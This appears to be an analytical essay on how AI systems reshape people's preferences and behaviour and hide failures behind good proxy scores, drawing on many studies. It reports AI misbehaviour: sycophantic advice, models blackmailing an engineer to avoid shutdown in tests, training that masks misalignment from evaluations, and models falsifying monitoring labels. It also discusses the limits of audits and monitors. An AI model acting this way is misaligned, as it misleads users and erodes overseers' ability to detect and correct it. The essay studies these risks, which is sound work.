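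The model can't distinguish manipulation from education, as Carroll and colleagues show by changing the story and keeping the numbers. An AI personal trainer can nudge a woman named Diana to exercise when she is tired. She doesn't want the nudges then, but she is glad of them once she has energy. Her case is mathematically identical to Bob's, although many people would approve of the trainer and object to the conspiracy theories. The table for Nadia would likewise fit Omar if poems replaced thrillers and detective stories replaced long novels.

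### Existing training methods and possible remedies

Carroll and colleagues argue that common training methods already make this choice without stating it. Recommender systems that use reinforcement learning usually count clicks or other engagement as they happen, so they reward whatever people want at the time. When developers train language models on human feedback, people usually judge a response after reading it, so the training comes closer to rewarding what they want afterwards. A model can then get higher ratings by flattering them, sounding authoritative or hiding information. These comparisons depend on simplifying assumptions about how each method works.

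Other developers first learn what a person wants and then train a system to provide it, which is closer to using the person's initial state. This can keep people from changing, even though it seems to remove any incentive to influence them. If a man starts therapy with a chatbot while he still endorses unhealthy patterns of thought, the chatbot may go on encouraging them after he would otherwise have begun to question them. Retraining won't necessarily help, because someone the system has kept from changing may ask to stay the same. The system then fits the preferences it helped preserve, much as a performatively stable model fits the data that its own use produces.

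Serving someone's initial aims can even turn them against those aims. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life once he had it. An assistant that served his initial ambition would urge him to become a poet and to remain one, however unhappy he was.

Shortening the horizon would stop the app from changing Nadia's tastes, since the app gains from thrillers only after six weeks. But a system that optimizes only for the next step may recommend clickbait, which gets a click now and loses the user's trust later. YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid this. Changing the horizon can therefore remove one kind of influence and introduce another.

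Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives and find that each one either permits undesirable influence or is too cautious to be very useful. Their most cautious proposal allows a system to act only if every version of the person that could arise would consider the result at least as good as having no system. The app could find Nadia cheaper copies of her books, which she would welcome in both January and December. It could not give her thrillers. But the rule would also stop an AI tutor from teaching Omar poetry, because in January he would rather have kept his detective stories. It also requires developers to know what would have happened without the system.

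These examples show that the objectives can fail, but not how often they do in practice. In 2024 Carroll and colleagues considered it an open question whether real recommender systems discover harmful long-term strategies.

### Proposals to govern how preferences change

Two proposals from 2026 treat changes in people's preferences as part of what developers must align. In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) want developers to regulate how AI systems influence preferences over time. They distinguish short-term wants, practical goals, identity and lasting values, all of which can change. Under their proposal, the changes should leave a person's values coherent and grounded in good evidence, and the person should endorse the changes on reflection. The system should also stay within limits on manipulation and leave people more able to act for themselves.

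Some of these criteria would have detected little in Nadia's case. She endorses her new tastes, as Friedman's obedient wife endorses obedience. The coherence criterion may even favour captured values, which Nguyen observes become clearer and more coherent than the ones they replace. The criteria are also hard to check because, as Kanwal and Tran themselves say, asking people about their preferences helps to form them. People are more willing to choose a medical treatment, for instance, when they hear its survival rate than when they hear the equivalent death rate. A developer who asks Nadia whether she endorses her tastes may influence her answer by how he asks.

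Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, model a population in which everyone has a personal AI assistant. The assistant's picture of its user, M, moves towards the user's values, V, at a rate λ. The assistant also pulls the user back towards that picture with strength α. Meanwhile the user learns from experience at a rate w, which moves V towards E, the values that would work best in current conditions. If E changes at a steady speed v, and chance and the influence of other people are left out, the gaps eventually settle at

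$$V-M=\frac{v}{\lambda}, \qquad E-V=\frac{v}{w}\left(1+\frac{\alpha}{\lambda}\right)$$

With v = 0.01 and both rates at 0.1, a user stays 0.1 behind current conditions if the assistant has no influence, and 0.4 behind if α is 0.3. The gap between user and assistant is 0.1 in both cases, so the user sees no sign that the assistant has become less suitable. Tomašev and colleagues call this kind of situation a trust trap, because people in the model keep using an assistant that agrees with them even as both lose touch with their surroundings. If the assistant updated its picture faster, with λ at 0.6, the user's lag would fall to 0.15. Tomašev and colleagues likewise conclude that assistants should adapt as people and conditions change.

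Faster updating would not have protected Nadia, because an app that learned her new tastes sooner would only have sent her more thrillers. The model detects a trust trap by comparing people's values with E, a standard independent of both the user and the assistant, but nobody can look up E outside a simulation. The model also treats a poor fit with prevailing conditions as a loss, although Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that resisting society can be morally necessary.

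In the model, E changes regardless of what people want, but real conditions often respond to people. If millions of readers came to share Nadia's tastes, publishers might stop printing long novels and her friends might stop discussing them. Her values would then suit her surroundings very well, and even someone who could measure E would find no gap between the two.

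## How people change when AI systems judge or guide them

Nadia and her reading app are invented, but researchers have tested how real people behave when software scores, advises or talks to them. People adapt if they behave differently because an AI system is judging or guiding them. The change is lasting if it continues after the system is gone. Adaptation becomes a hidden divergence only if the measure and its routine checks look fine while the purpose suffers.

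### Applicants who guess what an AI wants

*AI assessment changes human behavior* (Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse, 2025) reports 12 studies with 13,342 participants, which found that people describe themselves as more analytical and less intuitive when they expect an AI to assess them. In one study, 1,789 people ranked eight of their own qualities, four analytical and four intuitive, to win a place in a pool of research participants. The ranks of the four analytical qualities add up to 10 if they take the top four places and 18 if the two kinds are evenly mixed. The median total was 18 when people expected a human judge and 16 when they expected an algorithm, a difference equal to moving one analytical quality up two places.

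Goergen and colleagues calculated that if an employer required a score above 6, 27% of candidates would be selected only under AI assessment. The selection was hypothetical, based on participants' ratings of their own approach to tasks on a scale from 1 to 7. Other cutoffs gave similar patterns, but people rarely answer a questionnaire identically twice, so some of the 27% probably crossed the cutoff by chance. People who faced both kinds of assessor a few days apart scored an average of 5.52 for the human and 6.00 for the AI.

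When the same people moved from an AI assessor to a human one, their answers became less analytical again, so they had adapted only temporarily. Another group described themselves without an assessor and averaged 5.42, which suggests that people adjust their answers for any assessor, and more for an AI. An employer who saw only applications written for an AI would have no such baseline for comparison.

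Applicants were responding to what they believed AI values. When Goergen and colleagues asked people to write down why an algorithm might be able to focus on emotion and intuition, the effect reversed, and those people ranked their analytical qualities lower than people assessed by a human did. Telling applicants that a human would make the final decision reduced the original effect but didn't remove it. French householders knew that the tax collector counted windows, whereas job applicants who guess wrongly about what an AI rewards may change without coming any closer to it.

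In a field experiment in Kenya, described in *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020) used an app that imitated digital lending apps and paid participants if it classified them as high-income. Some participants could see how the app weighted each behaviour, and others had to guess. According to *Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification* (2021), people who could see the weights tended to change their behaviour in the right direction, though by very different amounts, while people who couldn't see them often failed to do so. When people adapted successfully, the app predicted income less accurately. Björkegren and colleagues also designed a rule that allowed for how hard each behaviour was to fake, and it did better than standard methods.

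### Captions written for ChatGPT

In *When an AI Judges Your Work*, Almog, Lippman and Martin (2026) paid 208 online workers to write captions for 20 photographs. They told about half the workers that ChatGPT would grade the captions and the rest that a graduate student would. A caption earned a $1 bonus if it ranked in the top 30% for its picture. Afterwards, ChatGPT and three graduate students each graded every caption, regardless of which grader the worker had been told to expect.

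| | Written for ChatGPT | Written for a human |
|---|---|---|
| Average length (characters) | 251 | 229 |
| Average time (seconds) | 85 | 94 |
| Captions with pasted text | 20.1% | 10.4% |
| ChatGPT's grade (out of 9) | 6.05 | 6.32 |
| Graduate students' grade (out of 9) | 5.07 | 4.97 |

Almog and colleagues conclude that people produce more work when AI judges it, but that the work is of lower quality once quantity is taken into account. Without that adjustment, the graduate students gave slightly higher grades to the captions written for ChatGPT. They liked long captions, and gave about one more point for every 100 extra characters. The captions written for ChatGPT were 22 characters longer, so their grades should have been about 0.22 points higher. They were only 0.10 points higher, which is about 0.12 points lower than expected for their length. A buyer who wants detailed captions might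 still prefer them. ChatGPT's grades are clearer evidence of a loss in quality, since it graded these captions lower even before any adjustment.

Participants in the experiment adapted over about 75 minutes of work. Whether a firm would notice the loss depends on its records. If it counted characters, it would see only an improvement. Its spending on bonuses wouldn't change either, because 30% of captions earn one whatever their overall quality. Almog and colleagues could detect the difference because they graded both groups' work in the same way. Grading cost $11.67 with ChatGPT and $6,480 with graduate students, which gives a firm a strong reason to do without the students.

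### Recommenders trained on choices they shaped

In *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017) simulated recommenders that learn from user choices that their own recommendations helped shape. This feedback loop made users' choices more alike than an ideal recommender would have, without a corresponding gain in how useful the choices were to them.

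The simulated users' tastes never changed, so the result concerns behaviour, not lasting change. The simulation also suggests how a gap between users' preferences and their choices could go unnoticed. Its designers had set each user's true preferences and could compare them with the choices, but a real platform usually has only the choices. Chaney and colleagues point out that testing recommenders on such data favours recommenders similar to the one already in use.

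Later work made the first result less certain. *T-RECS* (2021) rebuilt the simulation and ran 400 trials of each recommender to average out chance. Both versions measure the similarity of two users by dividing the number of items both chose by the number either chose. If two people have each watched three videos and share two of them, their similarity is 2/4, or 0.5. *Simulation as Experiment* (2021) then showed that the result depends on which users are compared. Chaney and colleagues had compared pairs of users whom the algorithm classed as similar, and these pairs changed whenever it was retrained. When the pairs were based on users' true tastes instead, some recommenders no longer made people more alike than the ideal one did.

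An experiment with real listeners supports part of this account. *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (Lerman, 2026) describes MusicLab, a website that ranked songs by unknown artists by number of downloads. Different songs became popular in groups that had started out identical, and a song's quality, as judged by a control group, was a poor predictor of its success. Without the control group, the download figures would have seemed to show what people liked. The ranking did not use AI.

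### Has AI narrowed the range of science?

*Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2024) examined 41.3 million papers in six natural sciences, published between 1980 and 2025. A language model identified the 310,957 papers that used AI methods. A second model placed every paper in an abstract space where papers on similar topics lie close together. In this space, batches of AI papers covered a range 4.63% narrower than batches of other papers did. Papers that cited the same AI paper were 22% less likely to cite each other than papers that cited the same non-AI paper.

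Meanwhile, scientists who used AI published three times as many papers as those who didn't and received nearly five times as many citations. If AI caused both patterns, this would be close to a hidden divergence, because a university that counted papers and citations would see only success.

But the 4.63% is a difference between AI papers and other papers, not a fall over time, and AI papers made up only 0.75% of the total. If chemists write fifty extra AI papers on one data-rich topic and carry on with all their other work, the AI papers will cover a narrow range of topics, but chemistry as a whole will cover as many as before. Hao and colleagues found that the availability of data was a major reason for the clustering, but acknowledge that they could not fully establish cause and effect. *When AI Meets Science* (2026) found a similar concentration, again by comparing two groups of papers.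 In most fields, the five most common topics made up a share of AI-based work 20 percentage points higher than their share of other work.

The best causal evidence points the other way. In July 2021 researchers suddenly gained access to hundreds of thousands of protein structures predicted by the AI system AlphaFold. *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science* (Hill and Stein, 2026) compares proteins that already had a known structure with proteins that had none. Basic research on the proteins without a known structure rose by 15 to 40% relative to the others, so scientists moved towards less-studied proteins. Early-stage drug development has not shifted in the same way so far. Scientists also kept determining structures by experiment at almost the same rate, so they can still check the predictions, although they now seem to use the predictions to help with the experiments.

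Bekkerman, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science*, looked for a change across 2.5 million full papers from 2015 to 2025. The variety of topics stayed flat in physics and mathematics. It fell in computer science, but the decline began well before ChatGPT and has slowed slightly since 2021. Most of the apparent sharp narrowing in biomedical papers after 2022 came from journals standardizing their formats, and it went away when the researchers removed 105 stock phrases, such as licensing notices and statements of who did what. The test might miss a modest narrowing, because two randomly chosen papers share so few terms.

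Two other studies found scientists ranging more widely. *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (2026) found that researchers who adopted language models cited more diverse work and were 11.9% more likely to cite books. *Scientific exploration, collaboration and labor division in the large language model era* (2026) found that research portfolios broadened after the models spread. However, the scientists whose writing showed the most AI use were already more exploratory before then, so the models may not have caused the change. Together, these studies give little reason to think that AI has narrowed science as a whole, though it may have drawn some scientists towards topics with plenty of data.

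### Words people pick up from chatbots

Early versions of ChatGPT used the word "delve" far more than people did. Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, tested whether people had begun to say it more often. They transcribed 737,083 hours of podcasts, keeping only episodes that sounded unscripted. They compared each word ChatGPT favoured with a weighted mix of other words that had followed the same trend before ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

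Between 13 and 18 months after the release, speakers on science and technology podcasts used "delve" in about 44% more episodes than the comparison predicted. In sports podcasts, its use fell slightly. The word declined from mid-2024 and eventually dropped below its expected level. By then people had learned to recognize it as a sign of AI writing, and newer models used it less. "Boast", "meticulous" and "showcase" stayed more common.

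An experiment with 496 people showed how chatbots might change people's word choices. Participants played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot that used one of two synonyms, such as "mug" instead of "cup". After three minutes of unrelated puzzles, they described new pictures aloud with no chatbot present. They used the chatbot's word 58% of the time and the alternative 23% of the time. Only 15 people had noticed anything odd about the chatbot's vocabulary.

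The change therefore outlasted the conversation, though the experiment tracked it for only minutes. The podcasts suggest that some words stay in people's speech for years and that people drop others once they notice them. Written text is weaker evidence than speech because a machine may have written it. *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages* (2026) found that AI-associated words became more common in news writing in 26 languages and less common in eight, but this can't show whether journalists' own vocabulary had changed.

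Saying "mug" harms nobody, so none of this is a divergence in itself. It matters for correction because Hardt's method for keeping language models close to human writing needs text from people whom the models haven't influenced. On this evidence, Yakura and colleagues go too far in arguing that human language can no longer serve as an independent anchor. Even in scientific papers, where AI can write the text directly, Bekkerman and colleagues found that the usage trend changed after 2022 for only 1,066 of 14,484 common words.

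### Judgements that move towards the AI's

Glickman and Sharot (2024), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, used a task with correct answers. Fifty people glanced at sets of 12 faces and said whether the average expression was more sad or more happy. Exactly half the sets were more sad, but people classified 53% as sad. An AI trained on their answers exaggerated this small bias and classified 65% as sad.

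New participants then judged further sets, saw the AI's answer each time and could change their own. Before they saw any of the AI's answers, they had called 49.9% of the sets sad. By the last round, they called 61.4% sad in their first answers, which they gave before seeing the AI's. People who saw other people's answers, and knew they came from humans, did not become more biased. When the researchers said that human answers came from an AI, people's bias grew, though less than with the real AI. An accurate AI improved people's judgement.

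Suppose an auditor had checked this AI by comparing its overall results with those of its users. The gap would have been about 15 percentage points at the start and about 4 by the end, although the AI had not improved. This small-scale reshaping of the users would have hidden most of the error from anyone who relied on them to check the system. Glickman and Sharot could still measure the error because they had blended the faces themselves and knew which sets were sad.

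*Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* tested people both while an AI was giving answers and after it was removed. In one experiment, 199 people did a simulated medical diagnosis task, about half of them with help from an AI that made systematic mistakes. The mistakes were easy to see and people could do the task well alone, yet those who had worked with the AI kept making its mistakes after it was gone. A follow-up, *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias*, found that a warning reduced the effect. The follow-up also cites a case study in which clinicians changed how they made decisions after repeatedly seeing an AI model's predictions. A hospital that wants to compare a prediction model with unaided doctors may therefore need doctors who have never used it.

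### Advice that people rate too highly

Flattery is the closest known case to a hidden divergence. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) first tested 11 AI models on requests for personal advice. The models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. One test used 2,000 posts from an online forum where members had voted that the writer of each post was in the wrong. On average, the models sided with the writer in 51% of them.

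Two experiments with 1,604 participants then measured the effect of such advice. In the first, people read about a dispute and imagined themselves in it. In the second, they discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. In both, some participants received flattering responses and others received more critical ones.

| Effect of flattering advice | Imagined dispute | Real conflict |
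|---|---|---|
| Belief in having been right | +62% | +25% |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −28% | −10% |
| Rating of the response's quality | +9% | +9% |

People also trusted the flattering AI more and were more willing to use it again. Training a model on users' ratings would therefore make it more flattering, and a satisfaction survey would make this look like an improvement. The researchers found the harm only because they also asked about the other relationship.

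Cheng and colleagues asked people what they would do straight after the advice, but didn't measure whether they later apologized. In the second experiment they chose ambiguous, fairly minor conflicts, so some participants may have been right not to give way. The experiments establish that ratings can rise while willingness to make peace falls, but not that the chatbots damaged anyone's friendships or that the effect lasted.

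### How to detect a hidden divergence directly

Lerman recommends measuring separately what people do, what they want on reflection, and how well they are doing. To apply this to chatbots that give personal advice, researchers could recruit 2,000 people who don't yet ask chatbots for such advice. They would record what each person wants from the advice and how their closest friendships are going, then give half of them a flattering chatbot and the other half a franker one for six months.

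During that time the researchers would collect the ratings and satisfaction surveys a developer normally sees. They would also ask the participants' friends whether quarrels had ended and whether they and the participants still met. Suppose users rate the flattering chatbot 8 out of 10 and the frank one 7, but friends report that 40% of quarrels ended among users of the flattering chatbot and 60% among users of the frank one. The routine measures would then favour the chatbot that did worse at mending friendships, and the study would have found a divergence that those measures alone would not reveal.

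To see whether the change lasts, the researchers could withdraw both chatbots and ask about new quarrels three months later. If the first group still settled fewer of them than the second, the change would have outlasted the chatbot. Equal rates would mean that people had only adapted to the chatbot while using it.

The friends' answers are useful only if the chatbots haven't influenced the friends too. Researchers might need to assign each school or town as a whole to one version, and choose friends who live elsewhere. They would also have to decide in advance which harms to look for, since a study that counts only quarrels would miss a loss of privacy. The study becomes harder to run as more people turn to chatbots for advice.

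## Whether the precedent of the state applies to AI

Researchers could still run such a study today, because many people have never asked a chatbot for personal advice. The history of the state suggests one way that opportunities like this could run out. Applied to AI, the argument has five premises:

1. AI systems will optimize proxies, and they will have enough influence to change what those proxies measure.
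2. Changing people or their surroundings will often be easier than improving the proxy.
3. These changes will weaken the signals that people need in order to notice and correct errors.
4. No independent check will be good enough to make up for the lost signals.
5. What people lose in this way will matter.

The argument depends on all five premises. If each is 80% likely given that the earlier ones are true, the chance that all five are true is about 33%.

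Suppose a city has 1,000 burglaries a year and residents report 70% of them, so the police record 700. The city puts an AI system in charge of police patrols, the website for reporting crimes, and safety messages to residents. It tells the system to reduce recorded burglaries. The system could lower the figure to 560 in at least three ways.

| What the system does | Burglaries | Share reported | Recorded burglaries |
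|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | 1,000 | 70% | 700 |
| Sends patrols to the right streets | 800 | 70% | 560 |
| Makes the reporting form longer | 1,000 | 56% | 560 |
| Frightens people into staying home in the evening | 800 | 70% | 560 |

If the council asked randomly chosen households whether they had been burgled, it would discover the trick with the form, because the survey would still find 1,000 burglaries. The survey couldn't distinguish the patrols from the frightening messages, because both really prevent burglaries. But the messages also keep people from going out in the evening, which neither the police records nor the survey covers.

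### How much could AI systems change?

A method that improves by trial and error will tend to get better at whatever people can measure quickly. In a passage that *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* quotes, Christiano points out that someone who wants to persuade Bob to vote for Alice can try many approaches and keep the ones that work. It is harder to use trial and error to help Bob decide whether Alice would build the kind of society he wants, because no quick result shows which advice was good. Christiano draws the same contrast between reducing reported crimes and preventing crime.

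AI systems can also apply this method in a growing number of places. Schneier and Sanders (2025) write in *Are We Ready to Be Governed by Artificial Intelligence?* that AI already pervades many parts of democratic government, largely without people's notice or consent.

The Belfer Center's *Seeing Like a Data Structure* gives examples of people adapting to software that ranks them or assigns their work. Songwriters put the catchy chorus near the beginning because Spotify's algorithms favour it. Podcasters mispronounce words on purpose because listeners post corrections, which the algorithms count as engagement. Amazon drivers have hung phones in trees to trick the system that assigns deliveries. Only the songwriters come close to reshaping, because listeners hear a different song. The podcasters have made comments a worse guide to interest, and the drivers have given the system false information.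 These are anecdotes, so they show that software can have such effects but not how large they are.

Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, doubts that AI systems will pursue goals relentlessly enough to be dangerous. ("X-risk" means existential risk, such as human extinction.) In one of Grace's examples, a system that runs Walmart for profit plans and forecasts much as a good executive would, without looking for ways to manipulate everybody's brains. Grace adds that if relentless optimizers tend to cause damage, buyers have a reason to choose milder ones.

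But the city's system could be very mild and still frighten people. It would only have to vary its messages and repeat the ones that came before a fall in reports. The U.S. News formula changed law schools although it had no goals or plans. The argument therefore doesn't depend on visions of all-powerful AI. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as social technology* traces those visions to myths at least twenty years older than today's language models.

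Grace's point about buyers is harder to answer. A council would probably stop the messages if it learned what they were doing, and residents who can't switch to another police force can still vote for another council, but both protections depend on somebody finding out.

### Is it easier to change people than the measure?

Firms already arrange work to suit machines. According to the Belfer Center, Amazon has warehouse workers perform precisely defined tasks alongside robots, and Uber and Lyft have drivers follow an algorithm's directions. Telling a worker exactly where to put a box is easier than building a robot that can find it anywhere. German foresters faced a similar choice, since planting spruce was easier than writing a timber table for a mixed forest.

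*Meaning Is Not A Metric* (Kommers, Antoniak et al., 2025) argues that large organizations standardize people's lives because they can't process anything richer. A music service, for example, can record how many times a listener clicks before settling on a song, but not whether she is working or entertaining friends. The anthropologist Clifford Geertz called an account that includes this kind of context a "thick description". Until recently, only people could write and interpret thick descriptions, so no organization could use them for millions of cases. Kommers and colleagues think language models can do part of this work, which would let organizations standardize less.

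A language model could have recorded every family's rights in the rice field that became parcel 12, whereas the surveyor's register had space for only one owner. A model can also read millions of pages, so the local variety that helped to defeat Lalouette's plan to collect French farming customs would not be a great obstacle.

This is a serious objection, because much of the state's simplification came from the cost of collecting and reading information. But simplification also came from the need to turn records, however detailed, into decisions. A tax bill needs a name on it, and a lender wants to know whether he can sell the field if the borrower doesn't pay.

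Kommers and colleagues' main practical proposal has the same feature. Social scientists often analyse text by "qualitative coding". A researcher might describe how enraged people use punctuation, then score each social media post from 0 (sign absent) to 3 (very strong). Under the proposal, language models could write a new code for each situation and apply it, while human experts check a sample. This would measure rage much better than counting exclamation marks. But once a platform has the scores, it can start trying to lower the average.

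People also adjust what they say to suit the reader, as job applicants did when they expected an AI to assess them. A model that read people's life stories might simply get more carefully written ones. Kommers and colleagues acknowledge some of these risks, warning that their approach could leave standardization in place and only make it "harder to discern". They also cite the theorist Karen Barad, who argues that making something legible transforms it. On this view, a recommender that measures preferences also creates the categories in which people can have them.

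Farrell's *High Modernism made our world* (2024) leaves open whether the precedent of the state applies to AI. A language model simplifies the text it learns from, but it isn't a rule, so it differs from the formal methods that Scott criticized. It also lacks *mētis*, the practical knowledge he admired. Farrell thinks such models might worsen the problems Scott described, ease them, or create new ones.

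For the city, at least, a better measure is now much easier to get. A language model could read every crime report in full, interview thousands of residents, and detect that many of them had stopped going out. Officials who reshape society because they can't cope with its variety now have less reason to do so, but those who want a number to fall have as much reason as before. Retraining can't solve this problem either, since even a stable signal may be a poor proxy for what it is meant to measure.

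### Who would notice?

In *The Moral Economy of High-Tech Modernism* (2023), the political scientist Henry Farrell and the sociologist Marion Fourcade observe that machine learning discards less information than a traditional bureaucracy and can sort people into much narrower categories. Netflix, for instance, places its viewers in more than 2,000 "microcommunities". Farrell and Fourcade worry that people who do not know about a category cannot consciously accept, resist or dispute it.

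The main example is consumer credit in the United States. Until the 1970s, lenders openly used race, sex and marital status to decide who could borrow. They also refused loans across whole neighbourhoods that were poor and mainly Black, a practice known as redlining, which was easy to see on a map. After the law banned such discrimination, lenders turned to individual credit scores. Some later models used very weak signals, such as the average battery level of an applicant's phone.

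A family in a redlined street knew that the neighbours had the same problem, and castes in Punjab knew which official list they were missing from and could petition to join it. Someone whom a model rejects partly because of her phone battery doesn't know who else it rejected for that reason, so she can't easily organize with them. Farrell and Fourcade offer a historical interpretation and don't measure how much protest declined. Statisticians can also compare approval rates between groups to find some disparities that applicants can't see, if someone records each applicant's group.

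Warnings can disappear inside an organization too. *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* describes a software executive who pays developers to reduce the number of error messages on a dashboard. The developers fix some bugs but also stop the program from reporting errors, so it fails silently. The executive sees steady improvement, while customers have as much trouble as before. The essay argues that training AI on human ratings works the same way, because it removes the faults that raters notice and favours the ones they overlook. One measured example is the flattering chatbots that people rated highly but that left them less willing to make peace.

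The essay gives two reasons why organizations that hide their problems have not already ruined society: the problems often come out after a disaster, and no twentieth-century organization could easily have wiped out humanity. These reasons address extinction, but the essay's example of leaded petrol is more useful for understanding slower harm. Lead made engines run more smoothly, and a laboratory test of the fuel could not have shown what decades of exposure would do to people's minds. The harm lasted a long time, but it did not destroy the evidence. Researchers could still measure lead in blood because selling leaded petrol had not affected blood tests.

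Another objection is historical. Farrell and Fourcade point out that the public did notice the failures of grand state schemes, and that officials largely ignored them. If the main problem was power, AI might help the people who had too little of it. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) argues that earlier technologies made government more capable but harder to understand, whereas AI could make it both more capable and easier to understand. It could put technical documents into plain language, point out the assumptions behind a policy, and make it easier for courts, Congress and the public to take part. The poorest castes in colonial India sent few petitions, and a chatbot could write one in a minute for people like them.

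The agency could still leave the petition out of its records. *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb* (2026) analyses public documents from three cases in which governments consulted communities about AI. It finds that official record-keeping favours input that fits the agency's categories and filters out the kinds that would most limit the state's power. An agency can account only for what it has recorded. If chatbots sent it 10,000 petitions, it would probably use another AI system to sort them, and it would choose the categories. Because the study examines documents, it can't show whether officials acted on comments they left out of the record.

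AI can therefore strengthen some signals and weaken others. It helps people most when they already know what is wrong and need to explain it to an official. It helps much less when they don't know that a system has classified them, or when they have stopped going out and blame crime.

### What a good test score concealed

AI developers have already met a small version of this problem. In 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported that models from across the industry sometimes behaved very badly in fictional dilemmas, with some blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) describe their attempts to train this behaviour away.

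They began with the obvious method and had Claude write tens of thousands of scenarios like the ones in the test, each giving the AI a goal and an unethical way to achieve it. They then trained an older model, Claude Sonnet 4, on examples in which the AI behaved well. They measured the training data in tokens, which are words or parts of words.

| Training examples | Tokens | Misbehaviour on the test |
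|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Good behaviour in similar scenarios | 30 million | 15% |
| The same, with more ethical reasoning | about 30 million | 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | 85 million | about 1% |

Kutasov and colleagues trained the model on scenarios like the test, much as a teacher might drill a student on the words in a vocabulary test. This nearly solved the problem as the test measured it, but did not reduce misalignment in separate automated audits, which covered other kinds of misbehaviour.

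Kutasov and colleagues call this kind of training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without doing much to reduce it. Suppose an auditor tries 20 of the test scenarios, with independent results. If the model misbehaves 22% of the time, the auditor has a more than 99% chance of seeing at least one case. If training lowers that rate to 1%, the chance falls to 18%. The auditor would then probably miss the problem, even if the model were as likely as ever to misbehave in other situations.

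Their next method worked better. They trained the model on conversations in which a person faces an ethical dilemma and the AI gives thoughtful advice. These conversations are quite unlike the test, in which the AI itself faces the dilemma. Training on 3 million tokens of them lowered the test score as much as 85 million tokens of the earlier kind, and this model also did better in the audits.

This case supports the claim that optimizing a measure can hide problems, though the researchers changed the model and not the world around it. It also counts against the claim that no independent check will remain, because a separate audit disagreed with the test and the researchers found a better method. Kutasov and colleagues still can't rule out harmful behaviour in situations their evaluations don't cover.

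### Can AI systems audit one another?

AI did much of the work in this research. Claude wrote the dilemmas, drafted the advice, and then revised the advice to match Claude's constitution, Anthropic's document on how Claude should behave. Without the final revision, the trained model misbehaved 19% of the time instead of about 1%. Developers therefore have a strong reason to keep using AI for such work, and human reviewers could hardly read tens of thousands of transcripts with the same care.

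One of the failed attempts shows the risk. The researchers selected training examples with their preference model, which predicts how people would rate a response. This worked even less well than the method that had cut misbehaviour only to 15%. They believe the preference model, like Claude at the time, was poor at judging how an AI should act in these scenarios, so it shared the fault they wanted it to catch.

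Shared faults matter a great deal to a developer who relies on repeated audits. Anthropic has described a plan to audit a model at several points in training, using many methods in parallel. If an audit found signs of misalignment, the developers would look for the cause, go back to an earlier stage and try again, so that correction would be continual within the laboratory.

Suppose a developer makes 100 separate attempts to train a safe model, and 90 of the resulting models have a serious hidden flaw. An audit catches 90% of the flawed models and passes all the sound ones. Nine flawed models and ten sound ones get through, so a model that passes is almost as likely to be flawed as sound. A second audit would catch about eight of the nine if its blind spots were unrelated to the first audit's, but none if they were the same. If only 10 of the 100 models had been flawed, a single audit would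 have let through about one flawed model and 90 sound ones. A developer therefore has more need of audits that fail in different ways when safe models are harder to train.

An auditor also can't rely on records of a model's training. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found that two models with identical alignment fine-tuning can adopt different values, depending on the documents they were trained on earlier. Developers can't assume that an AI auditor will report honestly either, since Anthropic has presented case studies in which advanced models falsified labels used in AI monitoring.

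A second AI may not help people check the first if they can't tell which is right when the two disagree. *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* describes a hypothetical medieval lord who watches an enemy pour water through a heap of manure and mix the result with coal and brimstone. One AI adviser tells him that the powder will explode. Another says that the ceremony lets the enemy see distant places. The lord doesn't know enough chemistry to judge between them, and could test the first adviser's claim only by mixing explosives in his own yard.

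People are often in a better position than the lord. Anyone who reads a transcript in which a model blackmails an engineer can see what is wrong, whichever system found the transcript. An AI auditor's independence matters most when it reports no problems, because people then have no transcript to read.

Christiano accepts that correction will work for a while, as people notice failing proxies, improve them and add restrictions to prevent abuse. But he argues that the systems will eventually become too complex for people to correct by reasoning about them. Correction will then also require trial and error, which needs its own measurable objective. Suppose the city has a second AI system choose the questions for its household survey, and scores each question by how well the answers predict recorded burglaries. The system will drop any question about evenings out, because the answers are poor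 predictors of recorded burglaries, and the council will lose its independent check without anyone intending it.

Christiano doubts there would be a clear moment when everyone agreed that things had gone wrong. People could still own the companies and elect the governments, and they might get richer for years while gradually finding both harder to steer.

The economist and investor William Janeway is more hopeful about politics. In *High-Tech Modernism* (2023), a reply to Farrell and Fourcade, he notes that Uber and Airbnb failed to brush aside the rules on taxis and hotels, and that American regulators have rediscovered antitrust law. He asks whether society is mobilizing against algorithms as it once did, in Karl Polanyi's account, against unrestrained markets. But political resistance is a good check only when people can see a harm and connect it with whoever or whatever is causing it,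 as taxi drivers could when they lost fares.

The evidence so far suggests that sufficient checks remain. Hospitals can count deaths, researchers can find people who don't use chatbots, and audits sometimes contradict the tests that developers train on. Christiano predicts that such checks will fail to keep up, but nobody has yet observed this across a whole society.

### How much would people lose?

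On the podcast AXRP (2021), Christiano guessed that the risk of failing to align AI makes the future 10 or 20% worse in expectation. He thought that certain failure of the worst kind would make it close to 100% worse. An expected loss of 15% could mean a 15% chance of losing everything or a certain loss of 15% of what the future could have been. The state's reshaping of society looks more like a certain, partial loss. Christiano's guess covers every way that alignment could fail, including AI systems seizing power, so it is not an estimate of the harm from reshaping alone.

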